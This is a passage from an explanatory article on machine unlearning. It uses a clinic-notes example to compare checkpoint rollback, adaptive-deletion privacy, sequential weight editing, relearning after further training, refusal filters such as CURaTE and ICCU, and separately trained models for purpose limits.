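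Handling withdrawals together saves a lot of this work. If the withdrawn records are spread evenly over the 144 rounds, a single rollback covers 72 rounds on average, so 20 separate rollbacks would cover about 1,440. A joint rollback must start at the earliest affected round and covers about 137 rounds. But a company that did this every month would still train almost everything twice.

Storing the checkpoints is affordable. At two bytes per weight, 144 checkpoints of a model with 100 billion weights take up about 29 terabytes. Keeping the training data is more of a problem, because the company can redo round 90 only if it still has everybody else's data from that round. So a promise to remove one person's data from the model gives the company a reason to keep everyone else's for longer. The company also has to delete the old checkpoints that contain her notes once the repaired model is ready.

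### When users have reacted to the model

In a loop that learns from users' reactions, D₄ would have been different without the patient, but the rollback formula treats it as unchanged. Suppose her notes made checkpoint 3 slightly more likely to tell customers to see a doctor. Some customers rated that advice, and their ratings were used to train checkpoint 4. Without her notes, they would have seen other answers and reacted to those. The company can't retrain on those reactions because nobody ever gave them.

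Cursor can redo the later rounds with the reactions it has, but these still carry a faint trace of her notes. They are also reactions to the earlier model, and Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current one. A standard correction in reinforcement learning weights each old reaction according to how likely the repaired model would have been to give the same answer, but it becomes unreliable as the two models diverge.

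With sharding, only one of the 20 models learns from the patient's notes, but users react to the combined answer of all 20. If the company then trains every model on those reactions, her notes still influence all of them.

A related difficulty arises with *adaptive* deletion, in which people decide whether to withdraw after seeing what a model does. Gupta and colleagues showed that SISA's guarantee then fails. Suppose a company divides 1,000 patients at random among 20 shards of 50. By chance, the model for shard 7 reveals its patients' details, and all 50 withdraw. Shard 7 is now empty, whereas a company starting afresh with the other 950 patients would put 47 or 48 in each shard. The repaired system is quite different from a retrained one, and the empty shard is a clue to who left.

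Gupta and colleagues prove that an unlearning guarantee for ordinary requests also holds for adaptive ones if differential privacy limits what the published results reveal about the system's random choices, such as which shard holds each patient's data. Differential privacy here protects those choices, not the patients' data. They also attacked SISA on three image datasets, and adding less noise than their theorem requires was enough to stop the attacks.

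Their definition allows people to add or delete data in reaction to published models. But it compares the repaired model with one retrained on all the data the company currently holds, including those additions. The company could therefore satisfy the definition and still keep all the data that people had added because of the patient's notes.

*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) argues that even complete retraining may not protect a deleted record. In its example, the model is just the sum of the records, and the database is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number withdraws. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

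| Database | Published sum | Who withdraws | Sum after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

The retrained model uses none of the deleted records, but someone who knows how people react can tell from the new sum whether the missing record was −1 or 1. Similarly, if many patients withdrew their data after a model exposed one patient with the same disease, the later model's weaker performance on that disease could hint at her diagnosis.

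Chourasia and Shah conclude that deletion can be private under adaptive requests only if the model also protects the records that remain. They propose using differential privacy for the current records, adding a separate guarantee for deleted ones, and keeping no hidden stored results that could carry old data into new releases. In the running example, the company would have to train with differential privacy before anyone withdraws, which would also limit the patient's influence on later reactions. A company that hasn't done so can remove her notes and replay the recorded data, but it shouldn't describe the result as the model that would have existed without her.

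### Editing the weights repeatedly

Changing the model's current weights directly takes less computation. The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, reverses training on the unwanted text, so each step makes the model less likely to produce it. This can work once but tends to severely damage the model when a company repeats it.

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 300 deletion requests in succession, where earlier studies had typically tried fewer than ten. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 600 texts that imitated personal information, copyrighted work and harmful content. They trained models on all the texts, had them unlearn some, and compared the results with a reference model trained only on the texts to keep.

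The paper's own method, FIT, skips material that repeats earlier requests. It chooses a harsher or gentler unlearning method based on how strongly the text affects the model's predictions, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for the request. The table below shows the results for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, after all 300 requests. The forgetting score measures how closely the model matches the reference on the deleted texts, and the retention score measures the same for the kept texts. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The last two columns show per cent correct.

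| Method | Forgetting | Retention | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO+KL (a gentler method) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

Gradient ascent scores zero even on forgetting because the ruined model no longer resembles the reference. Its forgetting score was already zero after 60 requests, and its general knowledge score is equivalent to guessing among four answers. FIT preserved general ability well, but between 60 and 300 requests its forgetting score fell from 0.90 to 0.73 and its retention score fell from 0.88 to 0.71.

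FIT's forgetting score on Qwen3-14B, a larger model, was 0.89 after both 60 and 300 requests, while retention fell from 0.90 to 0.78. The model's mathematics score ended at 74.3%, compared with 84.8% for the reference. If 1,000 patients withdrew each year and the company handled each request separately, it would reach 300 requests in less than four months.

Some of this damage comes from removing too much. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, try to remove only what the withdrawn data adds to the data a company may still use. The model would lose details specific to the patient but keep what other patients' notes also support, such as the usual course of her disease. The method trains the model to narrow the difference between its average predictions on the remaining texts and those on the remaining and withdrawn texts together.

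The size of the difference limits how accurately a detector can tell the two averages apart. If the difference is 0.01 bits, a detector that sees one predicted word can be right at most about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing more words could improve its accuracy. The guarantee covers only the model's predictions, so the weights may still differ from those of a retrained model.

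### Harmless training that restores deleted content

A company that edits a model's weights to remove content may undo the removal when it continues its normal updates. *Relearning* is the return of unlearned content after further training, even on other data. Earlier studies suggested that it happens mainly when the new data is on the same topic as the unlearned content. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that similar sentence form matters more than a shared topic.

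The researchers used TOFU, a test with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on all of them, then used one of three methods to make it unlearn 10 authors. They checked whether the model could still give those authors' full names, and then trained it further on one of two harmless datasets. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the deleted questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second dataset's wording had a similarity of 0.45 to that of the deleted questions, compared with 0.23 for the first.

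Training on similarly worded questions about different authors consistently restored more of the deleted names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the similarly worded questions restored names within a few updates, while questions about the same authors restored none, even with long training. The unlearning method SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but training on the similarly worded questions restored them completely.

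The deleted name seems to have returned because unlearning suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the name itself. Training on the same phrase with other names made the phrase likely again, and the deleted name came back with it. Yoon and colleagues also reran an earlier test with an equal number of training steps for each dataset. Most of the advantage of training on related topics disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much of it as text about Harry Potter did.

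One remedy is to paraphrase the deleted questions in many ways before unlearning, so that suppressing a single phrase isn't enough to satisfy the training. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which reduced the similarity from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning, the deleted names no longer came back. The model also needed fewer steps to forget and kept more of its other knowledge, with its answers about the other 190 authors scoring 0.41 for overlap with the correct ones, up from 0.10.

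This result is worrying for the clinic notes, because medical records often follow fixed forms. Later notes could share wording with the withdrawn ones, so ordinary training might restore them without an attack. The evidence comes mainly from small models and invented authors, and paraphrasing may not help against other kinds of relearning. FIT offers some further hope. Its forgetting score held up best among the methods tested, both after training on a mix of kept and unrelated data and after compression of the weights to four-bit numbers, which can also bring content back. A company would still have to check whether removed content has returned after each round. A model retrained without the notes doesn't have this problem, because it has no suppressed copy to recover.

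### Leaving the weights unchanged

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and use separate software to block answers to questions about deleted data. Further training of the model can't undo the blocking, because it doesn't change that software.

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) turns each deletion request into an embedding that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system compares it with all the stored requests. If the closest request is similar enough, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the model answers normally.

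In a test with real people, three withdrew at each of ten stages. CURaTE processed each stage in 0.04 seconds and added 0.01 seconds to each answer, while the methods that trained the model took about three to five and a half minutes per stage. On TOFU, with withdrawals in three stages, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.51 to 0.04 for deleted authors, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for the remaining authors. Yoon and colleagues' improved method left the overlap for remaining authors at 0.41, though the set-ups differ.

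Across four tests, the filter caught about 93% of the questions it should have refused, and about 10% of its refusals were mistakes. On a test of common misconceptions, the score for similar-looking but legitimate questions fell from 0.70 to 0.59. Bae and colleagues offer no guarantee against leaks and did not fully test deliberate attempts to get around the filter. They also say that a real service might receive millions of unlearning requests, and mistakes could become much more common at that scale. If each stored request had an independent one-in-a-million chance of blocking an unrelated question, 1,000 requests would block 0.1% of such questions, and a million would block 63%.

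*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) uses written rules instead. Its software groups the texts in a request by topic, and a language model writes a refusal rule for each group. When a question is close to one of the groups, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse. The company can discard the original texts and keep only the rules and a numerical summary of each group.

Pan and Wang tested this on dangerous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. With Qwen3-14B, ICCU refused 94% to 96% of forbidden questions and 3.3% of ordinary ones. Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 74.7% to 73.1%. In a test with 20 successive requests on TOFU, later rules hardly affected refusals for earlier requests. The order of the requests makes no difference, because the system collects the rules.

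Pan and Wang admit that the knowledge remains in the weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can leave out the filter. Rules also work better for broad topics than for individual patients. A readable rule against answering questions about a named woman's epilepsy would be a record of her illness. An outsider might infer even from a refusal that she had asked the company to delete something.

### Deletion for every purpose

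Unlearning suits a patient who withdraws consent altogether, because the company may then no longer use her notes for anything. But a purpose limit forbids only some uses. If the company unlearns all the clinic notes to make its shared model acceptable for support, it also loses them for research, which the patients agreed to.

Refusal rules can be more selective. Pan and Wang switched different sets of rules on and off for the same model. It refused 97.3% of the biology questions with only the biology rules on, and 96.8% with all three sets on. The company could therefore switch on rules against revealing clinic notes when support staff use the model and switch them off for researchers, but the notes would still influence the support answers.

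The company could instead keep one version of the model for research and another for support, each trained only on data that allows its purpose, as Policy Zones would require. If the company saved checkpoint 2, it can make both versions without unlearning by training one copy of that checkpoint on the clinic notes and another on the call transcripts. Each version then meets the purpose limits on all its data, which resolves the mismatch for support and research.

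If checkpoint 2 is gone, the company could try to make both versions from checkpoint 4 by unlearning the transcripts in one copy and the clinic notes in the other. This is a far weaker solution because the company would have to unlearn a whole dataset from each copy, the edited weights might keep traces of it, and later training could bring content back. For example, training on support calls in which customers describe their illnesses might restore content from the clinic notes.

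Running and updating two versions costs more than maintaining one, but withdrawals are cheaper to handle because the company only has to change the research version when a patient withdraws.

The company can plan these versions only for limits it knows about when it trains. If a new law later bars the use of support chats for research, both versions were already trained on the chats, because both started from checkpoint 2. The company then has to retrain the research version from checkpoint 1 or rely on unlearning.
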